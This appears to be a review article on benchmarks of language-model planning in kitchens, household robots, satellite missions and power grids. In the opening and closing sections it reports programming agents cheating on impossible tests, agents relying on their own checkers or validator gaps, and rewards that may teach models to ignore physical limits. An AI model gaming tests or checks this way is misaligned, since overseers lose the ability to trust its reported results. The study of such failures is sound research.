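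Training is a likely cause. Developers improve models at planning and coding largely by rewarding answers that an automatic checker accepts. If every training task has a solution, refusing never earns a reward. If a task is accidentally broken, as the ImpossibleBench tasks are on purpose, only cheating earns one. Zhao and colleagues found that training was steadier on planning tasks with one definite best answer, which gives developers a reason to avoid tasks without one. Developers could still add impossible tasks without losing that advantage, because "impossible" is a definite answer when a solver has proved it.

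The evidence that training is to blame is mixed. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test of unanswerable questions, for the finding that training models to reason made them worse at declining to answer. But GPT-5, a reasoning model, refused more of Sun and colleagues' impossible tasks than any of the other 11 models. In ImpossibleBench, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, while OpenAI's models showed less improvement. The models in these comparisons differ in many ways besides their rewards. A cleaner experiment would train the same model twice, with and without provably impossible tasks, and count how many impossible goals each version fails to recognize and how many solvable ones it refuses.

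## Plans for household tasks and robots

Suppose a plan tells a cook to slice raw chicken on a chopping board, fry it, and then cut salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. The cook can complete every step and serve the meal, but the salad may make someone ill. A validator that checks only preconditions and the goal would miss this latent failure and accept the plan.

To catch such errors, *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses a model kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects, based on recipes from two how-to websites. A program called the executor runs each plan in two stages. In the first stage, it takes the steps in order, checks each one's preconditions and updates the state of the kitchen. If a precondition fails, the executor records an immediate failure and carries on, so one plan can have several such failures. It also tracks changes that no precondition covers. For example,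 when raw chicken touches a cutting board, the board becomes contaminated, and so does any food that touches it next.

In the second stage, the executor checks the state of the kitchen after the plan has run. It records a latent failure for each ingredient that is contaminated, uncooked or unwashed, and for each appliance still on. The chopping-board plan passes the first stage but fails the second, because the vegetables are contaminated and served raw. Lu and colleagues call this failure irreversible, since no later step can clean the salad. Forgetting to salt a soup is also a latent failure, but it can be fixed by adding the salt later.

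The paper gives a cake without baking powder as another example of a latent failure, but the audit's published pseudocode doesn't check for missing ingredients or compare the finished dish with the one requested. An error-free plan in SIMMER is therefore feasible and passes a safety inspection, but it may not be valid.

### Errors in 100 kitchen plans

Six models each wrote plans for 100 dishes. The prompt listed the available objects and every action with its preconditions and effects. The researchers then tried two ways of reducing errors. In self-review, the model checked its draft against a list of common mistakes and corrected it. In foresight, it had to work out the consequences of each step before writing it down. The table gives the number of plans with errors under the plain prompt, self-review and foresight, in that order.

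| Model | Immediate failure | Latent failure | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74 / 63 / 38 | 56 / 14 / 17 | 87 / 65 / 46 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66 / 68 / 75 | 32 / 29 / 24 | 83 / 73 / 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85 / 47 / 35 | 29 / 16 / 20 | 89 / 56 / 48 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96 / 97 / 62 | 48 / 42 / 35 | 99 / 98 / 74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 / 98 / 99 | 52 / 46 / 43 | 100 / 99 / 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 / 99 / 99 | 46 / 39 / 37 | 99 / 99 / 99 |

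With the plain prompt, at least 83 of each model's 100 plans contained an error, and 29–56 contained a latent failure. The most common immediate failures came from failing to track the robot's physical state. The robot can hold only one object at a time, but some plans had it pick up an egg while holding a bowl. Others had it slice a lemon without first picking up the knife. Most latent failures involved contamination that spread by contact. Others came from cracking unwashed eggs or leaving the oven on after the meal was ready.

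Foresight roughly halved the number of faulty plans from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. It reduced immediate failures more than self-review did, but self-review left both models with slightly fewer plans containing latent failures. The two weakest models barely improved with either method.

The gains partly reflect hints in the prompts. The prompts for both methods mention hazards that the audit looks for, such as handling raw meat and then ready-to-eat food without washing hands, while the plain prompt doesn't mention hygiene. With only the part of the foresight prompt about tracking the state, GPT-5.4's immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan, but its latent failures stayed at about 1.1. With only the part about hazards, latent failures halved and immediate failures hardly changed. Like the models that recommended walking to the car wash, GPT-5.4 seems to have had the relevant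 knowledge but needed a reminder to use it, and a reminder helps only with hazards that the prompt's writer thought of.

Extra reasoning probably accounts for some of the improvement too. GPT-5.4 ran at low reasoning effort with the plain prompt and at high effort with the foresight prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6 used extended reasoning only with the foresight prompt. DeepSeek V3.2 ran with the same settings for both prompts and still went from 99 faulty plans to 74, so the foresight prompt itself helps. But GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did little or no reasoning with the plain prompt, and would probably have made fewer errors with it at higher settings.

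### Feedback that misses the hazard

An agent that sees the result of each step can correct itself when a step fails. In SIMMER, this feedback cut GPT-5.4's immediate failures to 0.06 per plan, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98 per plan. Only 10 of the 100 plans were free of errors, compared with 13 without feedback. The simulator reports impossible steps but not hazards such as a contaminated board. Lu and colleagues suggest that replanning also adds actions, each of which could create a hazard.

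In *VESTABENCH*, Sadhu, Chen and Pesaranghader (2025) found a similar pattern with GPT-4.1-mini on 100 simulated household tasks, 30 of which were harmful instructions the agent should avoid. When the model wrote whole plans in advance, its success rate was 10% and its safety rate was 8%. When it acted step by step with feedback, the rates rose to 42% and 24%. A second attempt with advice from a stronger model raised them to 54% and 38%.

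Feedback didn't help the agents in the Barcelona study, possibly because a single failed action ended the episode before they could learn from it.

### Dangerous plans that reach the goal

Suppose someone tells a robot to put down a knife and mentions that a child is nearby. Putting the knife on the table achieves the goal but leaves it within the child's reach. A safer plan puts the knife in a drawer and closes it. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) built DESPITE, a benchmark that can distinguish between these plans without an LLM judge.

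DESPITE represents dangers as conditional effects, which are effects that an action has only in certain states. Each task has a danger counter $d$, which starts at zero. If action $a$ is step $i$ of the plan, then

$$d_i = \begin{cases} d_{i-1} + \delta_a & \text{if } s_{i-1} \models c_a, \\ d_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $c_a$ is the condition that makes the action dangerous, such as a child being near the table, and $\delta_a$ is the amount of danger it adds. A plan is safe if it is valid and the counter is still zero at the end. The model's input shows that a child is near the table but doesn't include the counter or the rules that change it.

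The benchmark has 12,279 robot tasks, which a language model generated from household planning tests, a database of social norms and American hospital records of injuries. Planning software confirmed that each task had both a safe plan and an unsafe one, and human reviewers then checked the tasks. The researchers tested 23 models on a harder subset of 1,044 tasks.

Gemini 3 Pro failed to give a valid plan for only 0.4% of these tasks but gave dangerous plans for about 28%. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting was the safest model, and 81.4% of its valid plans were safe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also solved more than 90% of the tasks, but only 48.2% of its valid plans were safe.

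To separate planning ability from danger avoidance, Zhang and colleagues also ran the invalid plans. Whenever a precondition didn't hold, their program changed the state so that the action could go ahead, and then checked whether the plan triggered any danger. Let $V$ be the share of tasks with a valid plan, $D$ the share in which the plan avoids danger, whether or not it is valid, and $S$ the share with a plan that is both valid and safe. Across the 23 models,

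$$S \approx V \times D.$$

The formula would be exact if valid and invalid plans avoided danger equally often. It means that a model can produce more safe plans just by getting better at planning, but the number of dangerous plans that a robot can carry out may also rise.

Extended reasoning raised DeepSeek V3.2-Exp's valid plans from 51.5% to 99.3% of tasks, but raised danger avoidance only from 46.4% to 56.7%. Plans that were both valid and safe rose from about 19% of tasks to 56%, while plans that were valid but dangerous rose from about 33% to 43%. An impossible plan will often fail before the robot does any harm, but the robot can complete a valid plan that leaves a knife within a child's reach. A higher feasibility score can therefore come with more accidents unless danger avoidance also improves.

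Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models plan much better but improve only slightly in danger awareness. The share of valid plans rose from 0.5% with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to 52.5% with a 405-billion-parameter one, while danger avoidance rose from 41.4% to 52.0%. The small model's 41.4% may overstate its danger awareness, because a plan that does almost nothing triggers no danger, and the program skips any action the model made up.

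The formula's errors support the same conclusion. For DeepSeek V3.2-Exp without reasoning, it predicts safe plans on 24% of tasks, five percentage points more than the true figure. This suggests that the model's invalid plans avoided danger more often than its valid ones. If weak planners generally benefit in this way, awareness of danger improves more with model size than the scores indicate. The researchers inspected 50 plans by hand and agreed with the danger score every time, but that sample is too small to rule out this effect.

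Social harms were harder for models to avoid than physical ones, even though the tasks involving social harms needed fewer steps. In one example, a delivery robot interrupts a church service instead of waiting. Irrelevant options also made plans less safe. When the researchers added up to 64 unneeded actions to each of 50 tasks, GPT-5 mini still wrote valid plans for nearly all of them, but its safety score fell by 22.9 percentage points. A robot in a real home has many more irrelevant options than a short benchmark prompt includes.

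### Reach and collisions

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Collision- and Reachability-Aware Multi-Robot Control with Grounded LLM Planners*, tested whether language models can plan moves for several robot arms without exceeding the arms' reach or causing collisions. The arms stand at the corners of a grid, and each can reach only the neighbouring squares, so they have to pass boxes along until every box reaches its target. The model writes the coordinates of each move. A program then checks whether each move is within the arm's reach, whether the arms' paths cross and whether two boxes end up in the same place.

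OpenAI's o4-mini did best of the models without special training. It solved 37% of the tasks on a flat grid and 33% in a three-dimensional simulation, although a search program had confirmed that every task had a solution. In three dimensions, it solved only 11% when it wrote the whole plan in advance instead of seeing the boxes' new positions after each step. Seeing the new positions didn't help on the flat grid.

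The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, first on worked examples and then by rewarding plans that finished the task without breaking a physical limit. It solved 87% of the flat tasks and 53% of the three-dimensional ones. It also solved 79% of flat tasks with the arms in unfamiliar places, so it had learned more than a fixed set of layouts. Newer general models would probably do better than o4-mini even without this training.

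According to *Hierarchical Prompting with Dual LLM Modules for Robotic Task and Motion Planning* (2026), many language-model planners treat coordinates as ordinary text, so they give commands that are logical but physically impossible. Adding a camera doesn't fully solve the problem. *Geometry-Aligned LLM Fine-Tuning for Sequential Narrow-Opening Planning* (2026) points out that the model must then infer exact shapes and distances from the image, and any mistake can carry over into the plan.

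Robot designers therefore often leave geometry to other software. In *PhysV2A* (2026), a model that reads images and text interprets the scene, and a separate program uses the robot's joints to calculate what the robot can reach. In experiments from 2023 reported in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), planners that did not check the geometry of the whole plan completed many subgoals but very rarely finished the task. For example, a robot may be able to pick up an object in several ways, but only some of them allow the robot to do the next step.

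Software can also give the model geometric facts before it plans. In *Prime the search* (Lee, Joo and colleagues, 2025), a robot must bring wine and cola to a kitchen counter, but a closed door blocks the way and a grill takes up the space on the counter. A motion planner, a program that computes movements, works out a path for each object as if nothing movable were in the way, then lists what the robot would hit. The language model receives this list as text.

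Even with the list, the models' plans often included picking up blocked objects unless they were first prompted to describe the difficulties. Lee and colleagues therefore use the model's plans only as a starting point. If none works, a search program tries other actions from the states those plans reached. On six problems, this combination did better than both earlier language-model planners and search alone.

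### What the robot can see

The chopping-board and knife tests describe the scene in words, but a robot has to work out from its cameras that the board is dirty or the child is near. *PAC Bench* (Gundawar, Sagar and Senanayake) tested whether models can recognise objects' properties from pictures, what a robot can do with the objects, and what would make an action fail. When one block was holding up another, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised the problem in 90% of the scenes shown from the front, but in only 30% of those shown from the robot's own viewpoint. It scored 10–20% on recognising that one object couldn't rest on another, and most other models scored zero.

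Each of these scores comes from ten scenes, and some of the lowest results in the benchmark are hard to believe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0% on identifying colours in ordinary photographs but 50.2% in photographs from a humanoid robot. The questions were multiple-choice, so random guessing should have scored well above zero. A problem with the answer format or the labels seems more likely than an inability to see colour. PAC Bench supports the claim that results depend on the viewpoint more strongly than the claim that models understand almost nothing about physical limits.

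Objects can also be temporarily unusable. *ADAPT* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DynAfford, a benchmark in which a microwave may be in use, a pan may already have something in it, or a cloth may be dirty. The instructions don't mention these problems, so the agent has to notice them and then wait or clean the object. In one task, an agent kept trying to use an occupied microwave and failed after 797 steps. When the researchers added a check on the object's condition, the agent waited for the microwave and finished in 206 steps.

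On tasks with unavailable objects, the check raised the agent's success rate from 6% to 28%. A version that read the objects' true condition from the simulator reached 46%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is perception, not planning. Access to the true condition did add 18 percentage points, but the agent still failed more than half the tasks, so it must also have had problems other than recognising the objects' condition.

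### When the usual tool is missing

*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is a text-only test of whether a model can find another way to do a household task when the obvious tools are unavailable. In the main version, the 307 tasks have an average of about 20 hidden limits on tools and 22 hidden preferences. For example, a model planning how to remove the wrinkles from a suit learns that there is no iron only after proposing to use one. If it then suggests another hot appliance, it may learn that the user is worried about high heat.

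GPT-5 did best, with 67.75% of its final plans meeting every limit and passing a quality review by LLM judges. Only 34.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans did both, although it met every limit in 91% of tasks. Most of its failures were therefore plans that used permitted tools but seemed unlikely to work. Reminding models of every limit they had already discovered made them break fewer limits, but raised overall success by less than three percentage points for three of the four models tested.

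Gemini 3.1 Pro's low score depends heavily on the pass mark. To pass, a plan had to average at least 4 out of 5 on each of four qualities, and Gemini's plans averaged 4.06 for effectiveness. Slightly more lenient judges could have passed many more of them.

The test also makes household planning unusually difficult. Liu and colleagues set the limits by asking several models to plan each task and then restricting the tools the models proposed. This rules out the solutions most people would try first, at least one of which usually works in a normal home.

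### Why models did worse here than on formal puzzles

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68% of the formally checked tasks described earlier, but with the plain prompt, no model in SIMMER produced more than 17 error-free kitchen plans out of 100. The best models wrote valid plans for more than 99% of the hard DESPITE tasks, so the household setting alone doesn't explain SIMMER's low scores. Those tasks typically need about five actions, while a SIMMER plan needs about 25. If a model got each step right 95% of the time, independently, 72% of its 25-step plans would contain an error ($1 - 0.95^{25} \approx 0.72$), close to GPT-5.4's 74% rate of immediate failures.

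A recipe mixes many kinds of action, such as washing, slicing, pouring and baking. Each has its own preconditions, so a model can't rely on a single pattern. Some formal puzzles need far longer plans, but those plans repeat a few kinds of action.

SIMMER's scoring is also stricter, because it penalises hazards that the prompt doesn't mention. Without these latent failures, GPT-5.4 would have had 74 faulty plans instead of 87. GPT-5.4 also planned the meals at low reasoning effort, which widens the gap further.

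### What a hand-built world can get wrong

A hand-built world can exaggerate the number of errors by including rules that don't hold elsewhere. SIMMER forbids holding a bowl and an egg at once, though a robot with two arms could do it. The prompt stated this rule, so models that broke it did make a mistake, but the same plan might work in another kitchen. SIMMER's eggs start out dirty, whereas American producers normally wash eggs before selling them. In DESPITE, adding salt to a dish without first checking how salty it is counts as a danger, though many people would call it careless cooking.

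Such a world can also miss hazards that nobody wrote down. None of the checks in SIMMER's pseudocode would detect that a guest is allergic to nuts. DESPITE's actions always have the same result in the same state, so it can't represent a glass that slips from the gripper one time in twenty. Zhang and colleagues argue that robots in use would fail at least as often as models do in their test, because a robot also has to perceive its surroundings. That is plausible for a similar mix of tasks, but everyday tasks may be easier than the 1,044 hard tasks, which they selected because other models had struggled with them.

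In the robot-arm experiments, when o4-mini wrote whole plans in advance, its success rate fell from 37% on the flat grid to 11% in three dimensions, even though the three-dimensional tasks had smaller grids and fewer boxes. Ji and colleagues attribute the lower scores to physical limits that the flat version leaves out. Because of those omissions, a plan that passes every check on the flat grid could still make two real arms collide.

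## Engineering, energy and space mission plans

Satellites and power grids follow well-understood equations, so a program can check plans for them by calculating what would physically happen, without hand-written rules. For example, a satellite's orbit determines when it can see a town, and its turning speed determines how soon it can photograph the next one.

*AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 35 space mission problems, five of each of seven kinds. Each agent was a language model combined with software that let it read files and run commands. It had two hours, eight processor cores and standard libraries for orbital mechanics and optimisation. It had no ready-made planner, so it had to write its own planning program. It could run the validator on its drafts within the time limit.

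### How the validator checks a satellite plan

In five of the seven kinds of problem, the validator calculates each satellite's position over time. For a photograph, it checks that the satellite is in view of the target and that the camera can tilt far enough. For a radio link between two satellites, it checks that the Earth isn't in the way.

A satellite also needs time to turn between photographs. If it can turn at a top speed of $\omega$ and speed up or slow down at a rate of $\alpha$, turning through an angle $\Delta\theta$ takes

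$$T = \begin{cases} 2\sqrt{\Delta\theta/\alpha} & \text{if } \Delta\theta \le \omega^2/\alpha, \\ \Delta\theta/\omega + \omega/\alpha & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The first line covers short turns, in which the satellite has to start braking before it reaches top speed. A satellite with a top speed of 1° per second that gains 0.5° per second every second takes 30 + 2 = 32 seconds to turn 30°. If the camera then needs 5 seconds to settle, a plan that leaves 35 seconds between the two photographs is impossible, even though both targets are in view at the planned times.

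If a problem includes a battery, the validator adds the energy from the solar panels and subtracts what the satellite uses for turning, taking pictures and staying switched on. The charge must never fall below zero.

The other two kinds of problem, antenna scheduling and photo selection, come from older benchmarks in which the physics is already worked out. A plan only has to fit a list of time windows or avoid forbidden combinations, so these problems test scheduling more than orbital mechanics.

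Wang and colleagues call a plan "valid" if it breaks no rule, which is what "feasible" has meant so far. Most of the problems have no fixed goal, only a score from 0 to 100 for how much the plan achieves. An infeasible plan scores zero.

### Results on seven kinds of mission

The table gives each agent's average score. The last column shows the best result from specialised solvers or from published solutions.

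| Problem | What the agent decides | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | Best reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth observation | which satellite photographs which target, and when | 72.9 | 72.0 | 71.4 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 76.0 |
| Antenna scheduling | which ground antenna serves which spacecraft | 69.5 | 66.1 | 60.2 | 60.4 | 37.5 | 61.6 |
| Photo selection | which photographs to take, and with which camera | 61.9 | 61.9 | 60.9 | 44.0 | 37.5 | 60.9 |
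| Revisit design | orbits for new satellites that must see each target regularly | 69.6 | 73.4 | 71.0 | 76.5 | 0.0 | 71.0 |
| Relay design | extra satellites and radio links to carry messages | 64.9 | 57.8 | 35.7 | 12.3 | 0.0 | 61.8 |
| Regional coverage | which strips of land to photograph | 72.1 | 73.2 | 35.8 | 21.2 | 17.7 | 86.4 |
| Stereo imaging | pairs of photographs that show a target in depth | 68.9 | 0.3 | 13.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 96.1 |
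| Feasible plans (of 35) | | 35 | 35 | 34 | 26 | 23 | |

GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 submitted a feasible plan every time. On SCHEDBench, by contrast, GPT-5.4 worked without tools and rarely produced a feasible schedule. Being able to run code and consult a validator probably explains much of the difference, but the satellite problems are also easier to satisfy, because a plan can usually leave out any photograph that doesn't fit, while a project schedule has to include every activity.

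The best agent beat the best reference on four kinds of problem, by 1.0 to 7.9 points. In antenna scheduling, where missions compete for the same antennas, GPT-5.4 left 23% of a typical mission's requested time unmet, compared with 30% for the best published method. The best agent trailed the reference by about three points on Earth observation, 13 on regional coverage and 27 on stereo imaging.

Small leads don't mean much here, because each average comes from five cases with one run each. GPT-5.4's stereo score of 68.9 has a 95% confidence interval from 34 to 94. That interval accounts only for the choice of cases, but scores also vary between runs. When Wang and colleagues ran a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, three times on the same photo selection cases, it scored 64, 0 and 0 on one of them. The reference solutions aren't proven optimal, so an agent that beats them may still be far from the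 best plan.

### Solving the wrong problem

Wang and colleagues read the agents' logs and found two main points of failure. Some agents misread the task, and others understood it but couldn't build a good plan.

Claude Opus 4.6's regional coverage plans are the clearest example of misreading. The short instructions mentioned the files in a folder called "case", and in the run that Wang and colleagues describe, Claude looked only there. The document that explained the required format was elsewhere. Claude invented its own format, including a field called "roll_angle_deg" where the validator required "roll_deg". It then wrote its own checking program, which passed all 64 planned actions. The official validator didn't recognise any of them as actions, so it treated the plan as an empty schedule. The same thing happened in all five cases, and Claude never ran the official validator.

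Claude could do the necessary orbital mechanics, since it had the highest score of any agent on revisit design, where it ran the validator in every case. In one of those runs, its first orbital model differed from the validator's by about 17.6 km, and the validator rejected a photograph because the camera was tilted 30.041°, over the 30.000° limit. Claude corrected its calculations until the two models agreed, and the final design met every target's requirement with ten satellites.

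In 17 of its 35 runs, Claude wrote a draft or final plan before opening the main task document. MiniMax M2.7 did this in 15 runs, GPT-5.4 in one and DeepSeek V4 Pro in none. The software around the model may have contributed to these differences. GPT-5.4 ran in Codex CLI, which automatically shows the model the workspace's general rules, and those rules recommend using the validator. The scores therefore compare whole systems, and we can't tell from them which language model plans missions best.

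### A missing minus sign

Stereo imaging needs at least two photographs of the same target from different angles. They must overlap enough, show the ground at a similar scale and be taken close enough together in time. Kimi K2.6 scored 0.3 on these problems, although its plans were feasible on all five and it had one of the two highest scores on regional coverage.

The documentation defined the camera's sideways angle with a formula but didn't specify whether a positive angle meant left or right, and Kimi picked the wrong direction. From a height of 600 km, a camera tilted 20° sideways points at the ground about 218 km from the satellite's track ($600 \times \tan 20° \approx 218$, ignoring the Earth's curvature). If the target is 218 km to the left and the camera tilts right, the photograph misses it by about 437 km.

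The validator still accepted these photographs because the target was in view at the planned time and a 20° tilt is within the camera's limit in either direction. They earned no credit only at the scoring stage, which counts overlapping pictures of the target. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the tilt in two of Kimi's schedules that had scored close to zero, both schedules covered most of their targets.

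The documentation is partly to blame, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. But GPT-5.4 scored 68.9 with the same documentation. Kimi also repeatedly received validator reports that its pictures had zero overlap, which would lead an engineer to suspect a sign error fairly quickly.

### Feasible plans that achieve nothing

The second point of failure is building the plan. Small gaps are especially damaging in relay design because a message gets through only if every link in a chain of satellites is active at the same moment. A plan with most of the links in place may carry no messages. MiniMax submitted four feasible relay plans, but none served any demand. It sometimes stopped as soon as the validator accepted a plan, and sometimes relied on its own simulator when the validator gave a different result.

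Other agents found good plans but failed to keep them. In one revisit problem, Kimi found designs that met the requirements with fewer satellites but left a weaker design in the file to be scored. In another, it met the requirements, then began trying a riskier design and ran out of time when the file no longer met them.

Of the 175 runs, 22 ended with an infeasible plan and 16 with a feasible plan that scored zero. Claude's five empty regional schedules each scored about 21. The formula gives up to 15 points for using few actions and up to 15 for keeping the batteries charged, so they earned the full 15 for using few actions and about six more. Including these five, at least 21 of the 153 feasible plans, or about one in seven, achieved nothing.

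Extra guidance helped, but not reliably. Written procedures from human experts raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's regional coverage from 40% to 64%, and notes from GPT-5.4's runs on practice problems raised it to 72%. On relay design, notes from DeepSeek's own practice runs raised the share of demand served from 56% to 83%. But the notes describe solutions that worked on other problems, and an agent may copy one that doesn't fit. In one relay case, an agent served 92% of the demand without notes and 19% with them.

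### Keeping a power grid in balance

The generators on a power grid must match demand at every moment, because the wires store almost no energy. Suppose a town needs 20 MW in one hour and 80 MW in the next, and its only generator can produce up to 100 MW but can't raise its output by more than 10 MW per hour. A schedule of 20 MW and then 80 MW matches demand in both hours, but the generator can reach only 30 MW in the second. Starting at 70 MW would meet demand in the second hour but produce 50 MW too much in the first. *PowerAtlas* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses these demand figures and generator limits to show that a plan can pass a check of each separate hour and still be impossible.

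A battery could cover the missing 50 MW, but it loses some energy on the way in and out. *Market Power and Distributed Solar Integration in Microgrids under Limited Regulation* (2026) tracks the stored energy $S$ from hour to hour as

$$S_h = S_{h-1} + \eta c_h - \frac{d_h}{\eta},$$

where $c_h$ is the energy that goes into the battery, $d_h$ is the energy it delivers and $\eta$ is its efficiency. If $\eta$ is 0.9, delivering 50 MWh takes 55.6 MWh out of storage. A full 60 MWh battery that has to keep a tenth of its charge in reserve can use 54 MWh, which delivers 48.6 MWh. The town is 1.4 MWh short, although a planner who only compared 60 with 50 would see no problem. If the line from the battery can carry only 40 MW, a bigger battery won't help either.

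Operators also have to control voltage. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) gives the usual limits as 95–105% of the standard voltage, with no line carrying more than its rated load.

### Schedules written without a solver

Jiang and colleagues asked language models to schedule five generators for 24 hours on a simulated grid with 120 lines, and to assign 37 computing jobs to four data centres. The two decisions affect each other because the jobs use electricity. Each model had to write the whole schedule in a single answer, without a solver. A program then calculated the power flow in each hour, with a sixth generator filling gaps up to its capacity. The program added up the unmet demand, surplus power, and line and data centre overloads in megawatt-hours.

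All eight general-purpose models broke these limits. GPT-5.5 had the smallest average violation, 446 MWh over the day, followed by Qwen3.7-Max with 463 MWh and Claude Haiku 4.5 with 543 MWh. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the largest, 5,234 MWh. For comparison, a schedule that left all five generators off and ran none of the jobs fell 12,738 MWh short. These averages come from only a few attempts per model at a single difficult case, so they show that the models can fail badly but not how often.

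The individual schedules show how a plausible plan can go wrong. In one, DeepSeek V4 Pro raised output for the morning and evening peaks, as an operator would. But of the six generators, it left one out and switched four off overnight and around midday, when the remaining one couldn't meet demand alone. It scheduled 35 of the 37 computing jobs, but only 5.6% of the jobs, by value, would have had power. Qwen3.7-Max ran most of its generators close to maximum for much of the day. Its schedule produced 499 MWh too much overall but still fell 151 MWh short at the peak.

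Jiang and colleagues then trained three small open models, first on a solver's schedules and then by rewarding better ones. Training cut their violations by 89–98%, but none of the models produced a schedule that passed all the hourly checks in any of the 40 cases. More than half of the 120 schedules failed on format alone, for example by leaving out a generator or an hour. Falcon3-3B produced the best-formatted set, in which unmet demand made up 73% of the remaining violation and line overloads made up 1%.

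A conventional solver, limited to 20 seconds per case, passed the same checks in all 40 cases. The trained models took 19–57 seconds on average, though on different hardware. Speed was one reason to have a language model write the schedule directly, but this comparison shows no speed advantage.

*From Natural Language to Solver-Ready Power System Optimization* (2025) argues that schedules a language model writes directly as text lack the precision a grid requires. It proposes that the model instead translate the request into a form a solver can use, and that software check and repair the translation before the solver runs. Jiang and colleagues' results support that division of labour.

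There is much less evidence about batteries. Jiang and colleagues' grid has no batteries, so their results can't show how often language models would overdraw one.

### Finding the failures that matter

Grid operators also need plans that still work when equipment breaks. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can find the most dangerous breakdowns. Its model grid has 46 connections, mostly lines, and any two could fail together, which gives $46 \times 45 / 2 = 1{,}035$ pairs. The agents had to report the 20 worst pairs but could run the exact calculation on only 80.

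GPT-5.5 found an average of 30% of the 20 worst pairs of lines across eight versions of the grid with different supply and demand. A simple script found 52% by checking the pairs whose lines already carried the most power. GPT-5.5 had a tool that produced this ranking, so it would have done better by working down the list. Qwen3.5 found 8%, no better than choosing pairs at random, and its results matched those of a different ranking tool.

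GPT-5.5 did better at finding at least one very serious failure. On average, the worst pair it found was 96% as severe as the true worst. But an operator who prepares only for that pair remains exposed to the others, and GPT-5.5 missed an average of 14 of the top 20.

An older model, Command-R, found 13% of the worst pairs of failures but usually didn't submit its report, so only 2% counted. The agents could also adjust the generators in advance to make the failures less harmful, but none of the four language-model agents tried. A script that did so reduced the severity of the worst failures by 7.7%. The calculation covers only overloaded lines and parts of the grid being cut off, so a pair of failures that mainly causes low voltage wouldn't appear on the list.

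*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* describes GridDebugAgent, an agent built to repair power grids. It proposes a change, applies it to a simulated grid, recalculates the power flows and repeats until no limit is broken or it runs out of attempts. In one example, it repaired a grid with a disconnected line in two rounds. Recalculating after every change lets the agent detect when relieving one line has overloaded another.

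### Engineering problems without a standard formula

Satellite and grid planners mostly know which equations apply, but in open-ended engineering problems someone has to choose them first. Zhou and colleagues' EngiAgent study, the source of the strict definition of feasibility quoted earlier, tested this kind of problem with 53 examples adapted from published papers, covering markets, scheduling, planning and design, and control systems. A solution had to use the data in the problem and satisfy every listed constraint, such as conservation of energy, a device's capacity or a safety limit. Programs checked the numbers, and human experts confirmed each verdict.

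Zhou and colleagues illustrate the typical errors with an electricity and storage schedule for a community. A model may alter the data, add needless constraints, or break a physical law, for example by assuming an impossible efficiency. It may also describe a sophisticated method without specifying the variables and equations, so there is nothing to calculate.

When GPT-4o answered directly, it gave a numerical solution to only 12 of the 53 problems, and three of those were feasible. With DS-Agent, a system built for data science, it gave numerical solutions to 33 problems, but again only three were feasible. Most of the other solutions used the wrong data or broke a constraint.

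Besides its checking and grading agents, EngiAgent has a coordinator that sends each error back to the agent best able to fix it. EngiAgent produced 34 feasible solutions with GPT-4o, 40 with DeepSeek-V3 (compared with 15 for the best earlier system) and 27 with Gemini 2.5 Flash (compared with two).

Removing the checking agent sharply reduced the number of feasible solutions. When the agents worked in a fixed order instead of under the coordinator, GPT-4o's total fell from 34 to 25. All three models are now old, and the rival systems were designed for other kinds of work, so the figures are better evidence of the value of checking than of what current models can do.

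The same experiment gives a good reason not to judge engineering plans by how well they read. The researchers also scored each answer's modelling and reasoning from 0 to 10. With DeepSeek-V3, a system called MM-Agent averaged 8.1 but found feasible solutions to only three of the 53 problems, while EngiAgent averaged 7.2 and found feasible solutions to 40.

EngiAgent checks calculated numbers against a list of constraints. This can catch a design that exceeds a pump's capacity, but it would miss a fault the list doesn't cover, such as a bracket that cracks after repeated use. Simulating the design is a stronger test. The closest examples here are the revisit and relay problems, where the validator simulates the proposed satellites' orbits and calculates what they can observe or transmit. Those ten cases can't show how well agents design structures or machines.

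### Could an agent exploit a faulty simulator?

An agent that can test its plans in a simulator could find a fault in the simulator and submit a plan that works only because of that fault. None of these satellite, grid and engineering studies documents such a case. The closest documented behaviour is in ImpossibleBench, where programming agents cheated on software tests they couldn't pass honestly. A physical simulator is also software that determines whether a submission passes, so agents might cheat there too.

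The absence of documented cases is only weak evidence that they don't occur, because nobody designed these studies to find them and a plan that relied on a fault in the rules would look like a success. In AstroAgentBench, for example, the final scoring follows the same rules as the validator that agents consult, so such a plan would pass both.

The studies document plans that passed because of gaps in the checks. The AstroAgentBench validator ignored Claude's unrecognised actions instead of rejecting the file, and the scoring formula then gave the plan 21 points for inactivity. Claude appears to have made an honest mistake, since its logs indicate that it believed it had scheduled 64 actions. An agent deliberately maximising its score could have used the same gap, although 21 points is far below what a working plan earns.

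The grid experiment has a more serious gap. Neither the program that rewarded the small models during training nor the one that scored them afterwards checked how fast a generator can change its output or how long it must stay on or off. Jiang and colleagues checked these limits separately on the 54 correctly formatted schedules, and all 54 broke at least one. The models had first learned from a solver's schedules, which obeyed these limits, so the later reward may have taught the models to ignore them. The models may equally never have learned the limits. Without the same check from before the reward stage, it is unclear which happened.

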